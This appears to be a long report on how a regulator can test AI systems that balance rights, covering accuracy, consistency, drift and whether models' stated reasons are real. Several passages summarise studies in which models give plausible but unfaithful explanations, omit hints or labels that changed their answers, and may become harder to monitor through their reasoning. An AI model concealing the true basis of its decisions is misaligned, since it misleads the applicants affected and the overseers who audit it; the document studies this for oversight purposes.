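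GPT-5.4 usually covered all four steps even without instructions. The students found it weakest at the last step, where the court does the balancing. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him. He said they were about physiotherapy and a property management course. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4 predicted a violation because the prison had not examined what the pages contained or tried a milder measure, such as removing only the problematic ones.

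The court found no violation. It accepted that checking large volumes of printouts could overwhelm prison staff, that the pages might conceal messages, and that prisoners had other ways to get publications. It also saw no reason to replace the Turkish Constitutional Court's balance with its own. The facts given to GPT-5.4 included the Turkish court's point about the burden on prisons, but the model gave it no weight. Its assessments under the basic prompt and under the expert's steps each scored two out of five for proportionality.

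Raina and colleagues found the same problems in other cases. The model gave vague conclusions where the court was firm, relied on national rulings that a higher court had overturned, and tended to predict a violation.

### Can AI grade the reasoning?

Grading legal reasoning takes expert time, so researchers often use other language models to do it. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade the same assessments that the students had graded. The AI graders ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did, so they may be useful for comparing prompts. They were much less useful for judging individual assessments.

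When scoring thoroughness, the AI graders agreed with one another at 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. The students agreed at only 0.09. But each AI grader's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI graders are consistent but do not measure what people measure.

The low figure for the students makes this harder to interpret. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but nearly all were fours and fives, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The ratings are also too noisy to be a precise standard. If individual students agree at 0.09, the reliability of an average of three is 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect grader would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23 = 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is not bad.

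The graders' disagreement about proportionality is more worrying. The students considered proportionality the weakest step, but under two of the prompts the AI graders gave their lowest marks to the step on legitimate aims. An AI grader could therefore miss weak proportionality reasoning, the most important fault in a model that balances rights.

Engel and colleagues used only AI graders to assess the reasoning in their experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, average answer quality rose from 0.64 without added material to 0.78 with the organised plan. Some of this gain was almost automatic, because the graders rewarded exact citations and the added material supplied them. The paper's main "composite" score exaggerates the gain further. Under the stated formula, answers written without retrieval should keep their full quality score, but the published figures are a quarter lower.

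### How far the studies conflict

Both studies tested whether telling a model which questions the court asks improves its predictions. Neither found a clear improvement, probably because the models had already learned the questions. Only Engel and colleagues gave models passages chosen for each case. In the other experiment, GPT-5.4 received a general method and a list of case numbers, so its results do not show whether retrieved passages would have helped.

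Even the headline figures are compatible, because a model with a true accuracy of 85% could plausibly produce either one. The 95% interval for 17 correct out of 22 is 55% to 92%, which overlaps with the interval of 75% to 100% for 13 out of 13. The experiments also cover different rights, and either set of cases may have been unusually easy or hard.

They also don't differ much on whether good reasoning goes with correct outcomes. In the assembly cases, a correct answer had a higher composite score than an incorrect one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This link is weak, though stronger than the one Raina and colleagues found.

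A much larger test gives a reason for caution about retrieval. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs predict the compensation the Strasbourg court awards for suffering and other harm that has no market price. The court uses no published formula for these awards, so predicting them calls for judgment, although it does not involve balancing rights. The researchers trained the programs on 10,217 judgments up to July 2019 and tested them on 2,897 from December 2021 to March 2026.

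Always guessing the median award from the training cases gave an average error of about €11,000. GPT-5.4's error was €25,400 with a basic prompt and €16,300 with a prompt that took it through the relevant considerations. Adding as many as five similar earlier cases to the second prompt, with their awards and the court's reasons, raised the error to €22,100. A program that took the median award from similar earlier cases had an error of about €10,200. As in Chen and Zhang's experiments, precedents worked best when they were binding.

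Retrieval did help one smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose error fell from €16,700 to €11,700. Some of the difficulty was specific to predicting sums of money. In one case with 195 applicants, a model predicted €1.5 million when the court had awarded €7,500, apparently because it multiplied an award by the number of applicants.

Pu and colleagues also measured the effect of a leak by giving two AI agents the applicants' claims and the court's reasoning on compensation, which they had withheld in the main test. The agents' errors fell by about half. A regulator should therefore be suspicious if adding a document produces a very large improvement.

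### A minimum test

A regulator can avoid most of these problems with five precautions. Suppose it tests a model on 60 requests held out of training. Its officials refused 42 of them and granted 18, and the model matches their decisions on 48.

1. Use later cases. The officials should have decided all 60 after the training cutoff of every model involved, including any that retrieves or summarises material. The regulator should also remove guides and commentary written after the first of the 60 rulings. Pu and colleagues' split by date protected the programs they trained, but GPT-5.4 could have seen most of the test judgments.

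2. Report the majority baseline. Refusing every request would be right 42 times out of 60, or 70%. The model's 80% is therefore a gain of ten points over a program that reads nothing.

3. Count the errors for each outcome. The model might get 41 of the 42 refusals right but only seven of the 18 grants. It would then wrongly refuse 11 of the 18 people who should have won, which the overall score of 80% conceals.

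4. Give an interval. For 48 correct out of 60, the 95% interval is about 68% to 89%, which includes the baseline. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true ten-point gain over a 70% baseline, the regulator would need about 150 cases. It could collect them without shrinking its training set by running the model on new requests and keeping its answers from the officials until they have ruled.

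5. Have people grade the reasons. At least two experts should separately grade a sample that includes both correct and incorrect decisions, with a separate mark for how the model weighed the competing rights. Some officials' reasons should be mixed in without labels, so that the graders have a human standard for comparison. The regulator can use AI graders for the remaining cases only if their marks on this sample, especially for the weighing, match the experts' about as well as the experts' marks match each other.

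## Testing consistency and detecting drift

The minimum test scores one answer to each request, so it would not show whether the plumber would have got a different answer the next morning, or if his letter had mentioned the repayments first. A regulator needs separate tests for consistency and drift. A system is consistent if it decides relevantly similar cases alike, and it drifts if the way it decides the same kind of case changes over time.

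### The same case run twice

The simplest test is to send the model an identical request several times and count how often the outcome changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, did this with 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They gave each case 20 times to three models, now several generations old, with the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cause is hard to establish from outside the providers, but their computers may add numbers in a different order on each run, producing tiny rounding differences that change a close decision.

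A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found nothing unsound in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. One case about commercial speech depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and all three models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. The proportionality test includes the same question, so a regulator should expect some instability in rights balancing.

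Recent models on other tasks seem to vary less. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev judged five times whether chemistry answers met grading criteria, and 2.9% of its verdicts changed at least once. Luna, a language model in the same study, changed 11 of 82 verdicts between two runs. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes had 16 models choose the better of two chatbot answers. The models' average test-retest reliability was 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, and it fell to 0.91 on a harder set.

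These figures depend heavily on the number of runs. If a model refuses the plumber 95% of the time, two runs will have different outcomes 9.5% of the time, but 20 runs will include both outcomes 64% of the time. A regulator comparing two models should therefore run each one the same number of times.

### The same case reworded or reordered

For the next test, the regulator changes how the case is presented but not the facts. It can put the plumber's arguments after the search engine's, shuffle the retrieved rulings, or rewrite his letter in a lawyer's style. It can also present the dispute as the publisher's complaint about a removal, which should not change the outcome.

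*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses both rewordings that should not change the verdict and edits that should reverse it. The reversing edits matter because a model that refuses everyone would pass every rewording test. In the plumber's case, the regulator could add the detail that he retired ten years ago, provided its officials agree that he should then win.

When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two chatbot answers, the median model changed its verdict on 9% of the ordinary pairs and 17% of the harder ones. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on the ordinary pairs to 38% on the harder ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder pairs. Changing the amount of policy detail in the prompt had a smaller effect in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky experiment, where 95% to 96% of decisions stayed the same.

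### Two cases with an irrelevant difference

The third test changes one fact that should not matter, such as the plumber's nationality or the language of his request. The law determines which facts should not matter in a given case. Nationality is irrelevant to the plumber's request, but an asylum official needs to know which country an applicant fled.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a large version of this test on Chinese criminal cases. They changed details in 1,100 court documents, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial, to produce 177,100 versions of the facts. They left out cases where a detail could legally matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. With the temperature at zero, changing a detail altered the sentence the model gave the defendant in more than 15% of cases on average.

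Some of those changes may be the same noise that appears when a model is given the same case twice, so Hu and colleagues also looked for bias, a shift that tends to go one way. For each model they tested 96 values of the case details, about ten of which would look biased by chance at the 10% significance level. Fourteen of the 15 models they ran at zero temperature showed more biases than expected by chance. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences, as they do in studies of human courts.

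Hu and colleagues found fewer detectable biases in models with noisier answers, probably because the noise hid them. A regulator should run each version several times and compare the averages. They also found more bias in models that predicted real sentences more accurately. Training on past rulings could increase bias too, because a model that learns to match officials may also learn their prejudices.

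A model can refuse requests at similar rates in two languages but refuse different topics in each. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce about 3,100 Wikipedia pages and recorded the refusals. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But among sensitive Chinese topics, it most often refused pages on freedom of speech in English and pages on the persecution of intellectuals in Chinese. The regulator should compare the model's responses to each request and its translation.

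### Agreement with the precedent set

The last test compares the model's decisions with past rulings, using the formal conditions under which a precedent forces an outcome. Suppose the rulings settle 25 of the regulator's 60 held-out requests, and the model follows them in 22. An official should read the other three. The model may have missed a ruling, or someone may have coded a factor wrongly. If precedent is not binding, the departure may also have been justified.

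For requests that no precedent settles, the regulator can measure ordinary agreement with its officials, as long as it calculates the percentage and kappa on the same cases. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about a third, but correcting 85% for that gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.77. Much of the difference between 0.77 and 0.51 probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out.

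The regulator also has to use its own requests, because a model's rank on one test does little to predict its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 models by kappa on the ordinary pairs of chatbot answers and twentieth on the harder ones.

### Repeatable mistakes and hidden close cases

A system can give the same answer on every run and be wrong each time. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest that Norman and colleagues measured, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. If a model like this favours the side listed first, and the regulator's form always lists the search engine first, the plumber may lose on every run for that reason alone.

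A common remedy for unstable answers is to run the model several times and use the most frequent outcome. This makes the result more repeatable, but it hides which cases are close. Suppose the model refuses the plumber in 11 runs out of 20 and refuses a convicted fraudster in all 20. Majority voting records both as refusals, although the plumber's request would have been granted if two runs had gone the other way. The regulator should store the 11–9 split with the decision.

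Overall scores also don't show close cases. Jev's accuracy on the chemistry answers hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points. For every verdict that did change, Jev's average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

Getting the same answer on every run does not show that a case is easy. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three models on 500 appeals in which the judges had disagreed. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 447 of them, but it matched the court's decision only 53% of the time. The models gave inconsistent answers on largely different cases, and all three were inconsistent on only 24 appeals.

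### Equally accurate models that disagree

Repeating a case also fails to reveal how arbitrary choices in training affect a model's answers. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity detector 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close enough to a published detector's. On 34% of the test posts, at least two of the 35 gave opposite answers.

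The conflicts were more common for posts attacking LGBTQ people (35%) than for posts attacking women or men (about 30%). Some involved posts on which human raters had all agreed. Any two versions disagreed on only about 8% of posts, and on posts with a conflict, the versions split about 86 to 14 on average, so Gomez and colleagues overstate the problem when they compare it to a judge flipping a coin. The 34% figure would also probably have been higher with more versions and lower with fewer.

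These were small detectors from an earlier generation, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A regulator that fine-tunes its own model could still use the test by training five versions with different seeds and comparing their answers on the held-out requests. If two equally accurate versions disagree about the plumber, the regulator can't use overall accuracy to choose between their answers.

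### Where drift comes from

A rise in refusals can have several causes, and each needs its own check.

| Source of drift | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider updates the model | Rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the old and new outcomes |
| Changed policy | The regulator gives more weight to spent convictions | See whether only the affected cases change |
| Changed cases | More requests come from election candidates | Compare outcomes within each type of request |
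| Changed social norms | People come to think that minor offences should fade sooner | Have officials decide some old cases again without seeing the first ruling |
| Feedback | The model's own decisions enter the precedent set | Rerun the cases using only rulings by officials |

A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in the model. Suppose a model grants 60% of delisting requests from private people and 10% of those from public figures. If private people make 80% of the requests, the model grants 50% overall. If their share falls to half, the overall rate drops to 35%, even though the model treats each group as before.

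New versions can change outcomes with or without notice. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the Wikipedia pages and GPT-5 only 1.2%, in line with what OpenAI had announced. But GPT-4.1 itself also changed, without an announcement from OpenAI. In two weeks of August 2025, its refusals on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60% of pages.

When refusals of pages about abortion rose the next month, Dai and colleagues ran several pages 100 times each to see whether the rise was noise. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided reproducing it the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. They conclude that the rise was probably real, but they had no baseline of 100 runs from before it. A regulator should therefore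 collect repeated runs while the system is working normally.

It should also log the exact model version with every decision. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "jev-latest" and did not record which version answered. An update can also change the format of the answers, so that a program misreads them. Dai and colleagues had to write almost entirely new rules to recognise GPT-5's refusals. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) sets out an audit of successive MiniMax models that includes a check on whether the software could read each answer.

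### A monitoring example

Suppose the regulator keeps a fixed set of 200 decided requests. The provider updates the model, the regulator reruns the set once, and 14 outcomes differ from the old version's last run. The regulator should count the changes in each direction to find out whether the model has become stricter or more lenient.

If the update had no effect, the two runs would be interchangeable, so a change from delisting to refusal would be as likely as the reverse, even if most of the 200 outcomes were refusals. The 14 changes would then split between the two directions with the same probabilities as heads and tails in 14 tosses of a fair coin.

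| Changes in the more common direction | Changes in the other direction | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 18% |
| 11 | 3 | 5.7% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |

If 12 requests changed to refusal and two to delisting, the model has probably become stricter, with a net increase of ten refusals, or 5% of the set. The officials' rulings on those 14 requests can help show whether this is an improvement. If they refused most of the 12, the old version may have been too lenient.

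A 7–7 split shows no overall shift, but the update may still have changed something. If two runs of the old version usually differed on about four requests, noise alone would produce 14 or more changes less than one time in 10,000. The new version may refuse tradespeople more often and former politicians less often, leaving the total number of refusals the same. The regulator should therefore break the changes down by type of request, although with only a few of each type it will often need more cases to be sure.

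It should then run the 14 requests whose outcomes changed another 20 times each on the new version, along with some whose outcomes did not change. A request that now splits 11–9 between delisting and refusal is a close case. If the new version refuses a request all 20 times and the old version delisted it just as reliably, the update has changed the decision.

### A change of policy in CaseLaw

In CaseLaw, which Lu and colleagues at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu described in November 2026, moderators carry out a policy change by relabelling stored cases. A model called NoteCap first extracts a new post's suspicious passages, main claim, topic and style of expression. A search program then finds the 16 most similar stored cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post meets it. The label with the most votes wins, and higher average similarity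 breaks ties. If no case votes, the post goes to a person.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts that set men and women against each other, which 20 moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Exemptions were then added to the policy, such as one for factual discussion of a single individual. These exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels. Class-RAG is a fine-tuned model that also receives the policy and retrieved examples.

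| System | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points on either measure, while the other two lost 11 points or more. This is good evidence that relabelling stored cases can carry out a policy change without retraining. The relabelling is still a lot of work, since about 8,000 stored cases needed new labels if they changed at the same rate as the whole collection.

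CaseLaw had a library of 40,000 cases and NoteCap had learned from 100,000 annotated posts, so the experiment is not evidence about small precedent sets. When Lu and colleagues cut CaseLaw's library to 1,000 cases, macro-F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0%, and even that library was more than three times the size of the regulator's.

The choice of extraction model also affected repeatability. With GPT-6.1-sol in place of NoteCap, the five closest cases changed at least once in five runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of the others. With NoteCap they never changed. A simpler version that searched on the raw text of the posts was also stable from run to run, but its precision and recall were only 65% to 69%.

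### Model decisions that become precedents

CaseLaw's library also grows from the system's own decisions. Moderators check a sample from each batch of logged cases, and the batch can enter the library if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. With a sample of 100, though, a batch with only 92% of its labels right would pass about 18% of the time, and even a batch that is 95% right adds 50 wrong labels per 1,000 cases.

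Those errors can multiply. If the model wrongly refuses one plumber and the refusal enters the precedent set, it can count toward refusing the next plumber, and that refusal can count toward refusing a third. The library then fills with similar cases that share one mistake. Lu and colleagues did not test this loop, but they measured how two of its likely effects change performance. Macro-F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5% when near-duplicates made up 75% of the library, and to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest.

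A regulator with 300 rulings has little to gain from this risk. It should record whether a person or the model made each decision, and use the model's decision as a precedent only after an official has decided the same request without seeing the model's answer. The fixed monitoring set should contain only requests that officials decided on their own.

### When change is legitimate

The law on balancing rights is supposed to develop, so a regulator should not treat every change as a fault. The plumber may still ask why he lost when a similar tradesman won last year. A good answer would be that a court has since given more weight to customers' safety, or that the regulator has adopted a new policy, published its reasons and applied it to everyone from a certain date. "The provider updated the model" is a bad answer, even if the new outcome is better, because nobody with authority chose the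 change. The regulator can fix this by reviewing the cases whose outcomes changed, then either openly adopting the new approach or correcting the model.

Gradual change is harder to judge. Courts also shift without announcing it, and a model that never changed would keep applying the views of 2026 long after officials had abandoned them. If officials decided some old requests afresh each year, the regulator could see whether their views had changed, but not why. The same figures could result from a new consensus about old convictions or from a change of staff, as the fall in US asylum grants illustrates. Before updating the model, the regulator should read the officials' reasons and decide whether to endorse the shift.

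After approving a change, officials can test whether the model has made that change and no other by checking which outcomes changed as well as how many. Suppose they mark 20 of the 200 monitoring requests as ones that the new policy should reverse. After the update, 26 outcomes change, but only 17 of them are among the 20. The model has missed three intended changes and made nine unintended ones.

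## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the plumber's name is Marek Nowak. The model refuses his request, citing the public's interest in knowing about a tradesman's past dishonesty. The regulator then changes only the name, to Mark Newman, and runs each version 20 times. The model refuses Nowak 19 times and Newman twice.

The stated reason is plausible, because public interest is a good reason to keep the link and an official who read only the refusal would probably accept it. But it is not faithful, because the public's interest is the same under either name and can't explain why the decisions differ. Public interest may still have played a part, for example if the model refuses only when the applicant has a foreign-sounding name and the report is also of some public interest. The stated reason would then be true but would leave out the applicant's name, which decided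 the case.

### Removing a cited factor

The most direct test is to remove or reverse the factor that the model cites. Suppose the model refuses 100 requests and cites the applicant's public role in every one. The regulator rewrites the requests so that the applicants are private people and changes nothing else. The model then grants 35 of them.

It would be a mistake to report that the model's reasons are faithful 35% of the time, because in the other 65 cases the public role may also have been a real reason, alongside another strong enough to support the refusal by itself. For example, a former mayor who was convicted of fraud last year and now sells pensions would probably be refused even if he had never held office.

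*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how common this can be under written rules, where the true reasons are known. US public housing rules exclude families that have net assets over $100,000 or own a suitable home. A language model explained one refusal by citing the family's assets. That was correct, but the family also owned a home, so the agency would have refused it again even with assets under the limit.

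Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules, on US benefits and access to computer systems, into programs. In six of them, at least 95% of refusals with two or more independent reasons would stand no matter which single reason was fixed. A model that correctly cited one reason in each of these cases would score close to zero on the removal test. The figures count every possible combination of facts once, so they don't show how many real applicants are in this position.

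The 35% could also be too high. If six of the 100 outcomes change when the regulator reruns the original requests, noise probably explains some of the 35. An edit can also remove more than it should. For example, turning a mayor into a private person changes the subject of a report about the mayor's expenses.

For the 65 unchanged refusals, the regulator can remove the other cited factors and keep the public role. If the model still refuses, and grants the request only when the role is also removed, the role was enough to support the refusal without the other cited factors. Suppose this happens in 40 of the 65 cases. The role then made a difference in 75 of the 100 cases, though in 40 of them only after the regulator had removed other reasons. In the remaining 25, either the role had no effect or an uncited factor was supporting the refusal.

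As a comparison, the regulator should also remove the public role from refusals where the applicant had one but the model did not cite it. If 35% of those also become grants, the regulator cannot tell from the model's citations of public role when the role mattered.

### Changing the law the model cites

The best test of this kind on legal decisions is *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026). The researchers kept the facts of each case fixed and changed the legal question. For example, they asked whether a state had violated the right to private life, then whether it had violated the ban on torture. They tested seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 30 cases per comparison.

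The models were prompted to name the legal authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. But changing the question altered the verdict in only 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, depending on the model and the question. For clauses in confidentiality agreements, the range was 43% to 50%.

Some unchanged verdicts were correct, since a state may have violated neither right. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 12 contract cases where the two questions had different answers. A perfect model would change its verdict in all 12, but these models changed theirs 50% to 67% of the time.

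Ordinary mistakes could explain that result. A model's verdicts differ when it gets both questions right or both wrong. If its errors are independent, the earlier formula for agreement between two experts gives how often this happens. The models were 58% to 77% accurate on the contract questions, so their verdicts would differ 51% to 64% of the time. The study is good evidence that naming the right law does not guarantee a verdict based on it, but weaker evidence that the models ignored the law they named, because they may have tried to apply it and got it wrong.

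In a separate test on US cases, the researchers replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe". This changed the model's choice of legal principle in at most 22% of cases, possibly because the surrounding text was enough to find the answer without the name. To test whether a precedent matters, a regulator should replace the whole ruling with one that came out the other way.

### Changing a factor the model did not cite

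The name swap in Nowak's case changes something the model never mentioned. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a general measure. It makes one edit to the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the edit. An explanation counts against the model if it omits an edit that changed the decision or mentions one that had no effect.

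Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. The researchers added labels such as "written recently (in 2025)" without changing the texts. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950. With the labels reversed, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. None of the explanations from either model mentioned a label, and the reasons given were qualities such as clarity and completeness.

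Both models are now old, and asking for a brief reason makes omissions more likely. Still, a regulator that handles old news reports should check whether dates affect its model in ways the stated reasons don't reveal.

If changing an uncited factor changes the model's decision, its explanation is incomplete. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, because the regulator can only test for influences it thinks of. It might try names and nationalities but never discover that the model favours letters without spelling mistakes.

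The test also can't show why the model left something out. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model writes its explanation in a separate computation from the one that produced its answer. The second computation might not use the hidden influence at all, or might use it without naming it. Nowak gets a misleading explanation either way, but a developer trying to fix the problem would need to know which had happened, and couldn't find out from more transcripts.

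### What reasoning models disclose

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers test whether this reasoning gives the real basis for the answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest such test among the studies discussed here, covering 12 open reasoning models, 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to the user's own opinion (53.9%) or to consistency (35.5%). The low rate for consistency is worrying for a system that learns from past rulings.

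Tests in 2025 reported rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate depends on how researchers classify the text. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The higher figures from 2026 therefore do not prove that models have become more candid.

Applicants usually see only the final answer, which discloses much less than the reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed 10,506 answers from the same experiment, all of which matched a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning and the final answer differed in whether they acknowledged the hint's influence. The figure was 92.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model that acknowledged hints most often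 in Young's test. Some of these answers may have matched the hint by chance, in which case the model had nothing to disclose.

A regulator should therefore store the reasoning text with each decision and search it for factors missing from the reasons sent to the applicant. But disclosure rates could be lower for rights balancing than for exam questions, because a hint in an exam question is easier to recognise than a name that slightly shifts the weight given to the public interest.

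The reasoning text may also become less useful. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning, and Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they improve (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

### Predicting the next decision

If the stated reasons describe how a model decides, they should help a reader predict what it will do next. A regulator can show an official Nowak's refusal and a similar request from an electrician, then ask the official to predict what the model will decide. A second official makes the same prediction after also reading the reasons for Nowak's refusal.

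Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this on a large scale, with five language models as the readers. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in age or two employees with different salaries. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

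If readers predict 70% of decisions correctly without the reasons and 79% with them, they make 30% fewer wrong predictions (0.09 / 0.30). In the study, this gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped readers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This is some of the best evidence that models' explanations contain information about how they decide, and aren't just sensible arguments for the answer.

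Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Like the public interest in Nowak's case, the stated principle applied equally to both versions, so it could not explain why the choice changed.

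Larger models seem to explain themselves better, up to a point. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for an edit to the input that would reverse their decision, and larger models more often found one that worked. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among small models but no clear one among the leading commercial models.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human readers benefited when an explanation stated a criterion that the model later applied. Persuasive explanations without one could distract them. "Public interest outweighs privacy here" is probably of little use to an official, but "I give more weight to dishonesty when the applicant still takes deposits" gives them a prediction to check.

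A good prediction still does not prove that the cited factor caused the decision. If most applicants with foreign-sounding names in the regulator's files were also tradespeople, an official told that the model is strict with tradespeople would often predict correctly, even if the model was reacting to names. The regulator would need the name swap to tell which factor affected the decisions.

### Checking the precedents

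Citations are the easiest part of an explanation to check. A program can look up whether each cited ruling exists and whether a later one has overturned it. Someone then has to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models had to write reasons in the style of the board's real judgments, and one of their main weaknesses was citing legal provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist. To reduce this risk, the researchers restricted the reasons to provisions and facts that an earlier step had extracted. A regulator can similarly reject any draft that cites a ruling outside the retrieved set.

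These checks catch false reasons, but a ruling can be real and accurately described and still have had no effect on the decision. To find out, the regulator still has to replace the ruling and see whether the decision changes.

### Looking inside the model

As a language model reads a case, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether these numbers contain the factors lawyers use. They tested for the 26 trade secret factors from CATO, such as whether a company had taken security measures.

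The researchers had one language model write thousands of short passages and others check which factors each contained. A human check of 220 passages agreed with these labels 98.6% of the time. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect each factor from the activations of three small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a passage with the factor gets a higher score than one without it. AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model, compared with 0.5 for chance.

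However, a classifier that used only words and word pairs did almost as well, so the activations may reflect phrases such as "no access controls" rather than any grasp of the legal idea. The researchers also broke the activations into thousands of features and found single features that could detect each factor, with AUCs of 0.86 to 1.00. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best detector for two factors that a lawyer would need to distinguish: that the defendant could have worked out the secret from the product, and that the defendant had done so.

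A larger problem is that a model can contain information without using it. It might register that Nowak still works as a plumber and cite that fact, but base its decision on his name. Zhang and Ashley did not test whether the factors affect what a model writes. They suggest suppressing or amplifying a feature and checking whether the output changes, which would be the removal test done inside the model. A regulator that rents a commercial model usually can't do this because it has no access to the activations.

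### Decisions that follow from their reasons

Instead of testing the reasons afterwards, developers can have a program calculate the decision from them. Chen and Zhang's procedure counts the outcomes of the relevant precedents as votes, so the explanation "three of the five relevant rulings went against you" correctly describes how the final step worked.

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) uses arguments instead of votes. The program starts with a default outcome, such as rejecting a credit card application. An earlier approval can challenge the default if the new applicant has all the factors in that case. An earlier rejection can defeat the challenge if it has all the approval's factors plus at least one more, and the new applicant has all of them too. The default stands if the program can defeat every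 challenge.

Suppose the bank once rejected someone with a limited credit history, but approved someone else with a limited history, a low income and a long, stable career. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The earlier approval can't challenge the default of rejection, because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the long career, so the answer is rejection. The list of challenges and replies used to calculate the answer is also its explanation.

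In this system, a language model reads each past case as ordinary text, decides whether the new applicant's factors cover it, and extracts the matching factors. The table shows how often GPT-4o reached the correct outcome with this method and with a single prompt containing all the cases. The test used ten factors in total, and the figures are averages over the two possible defaults.

| Method | New case has 6 factors | 8 factors | All 10 factors |
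|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 57% | 54% | 49% |
| Single prompt with the argument rules | 59% | 50% | 36% |
| Calculated argument | 35% | 70% | 97% |

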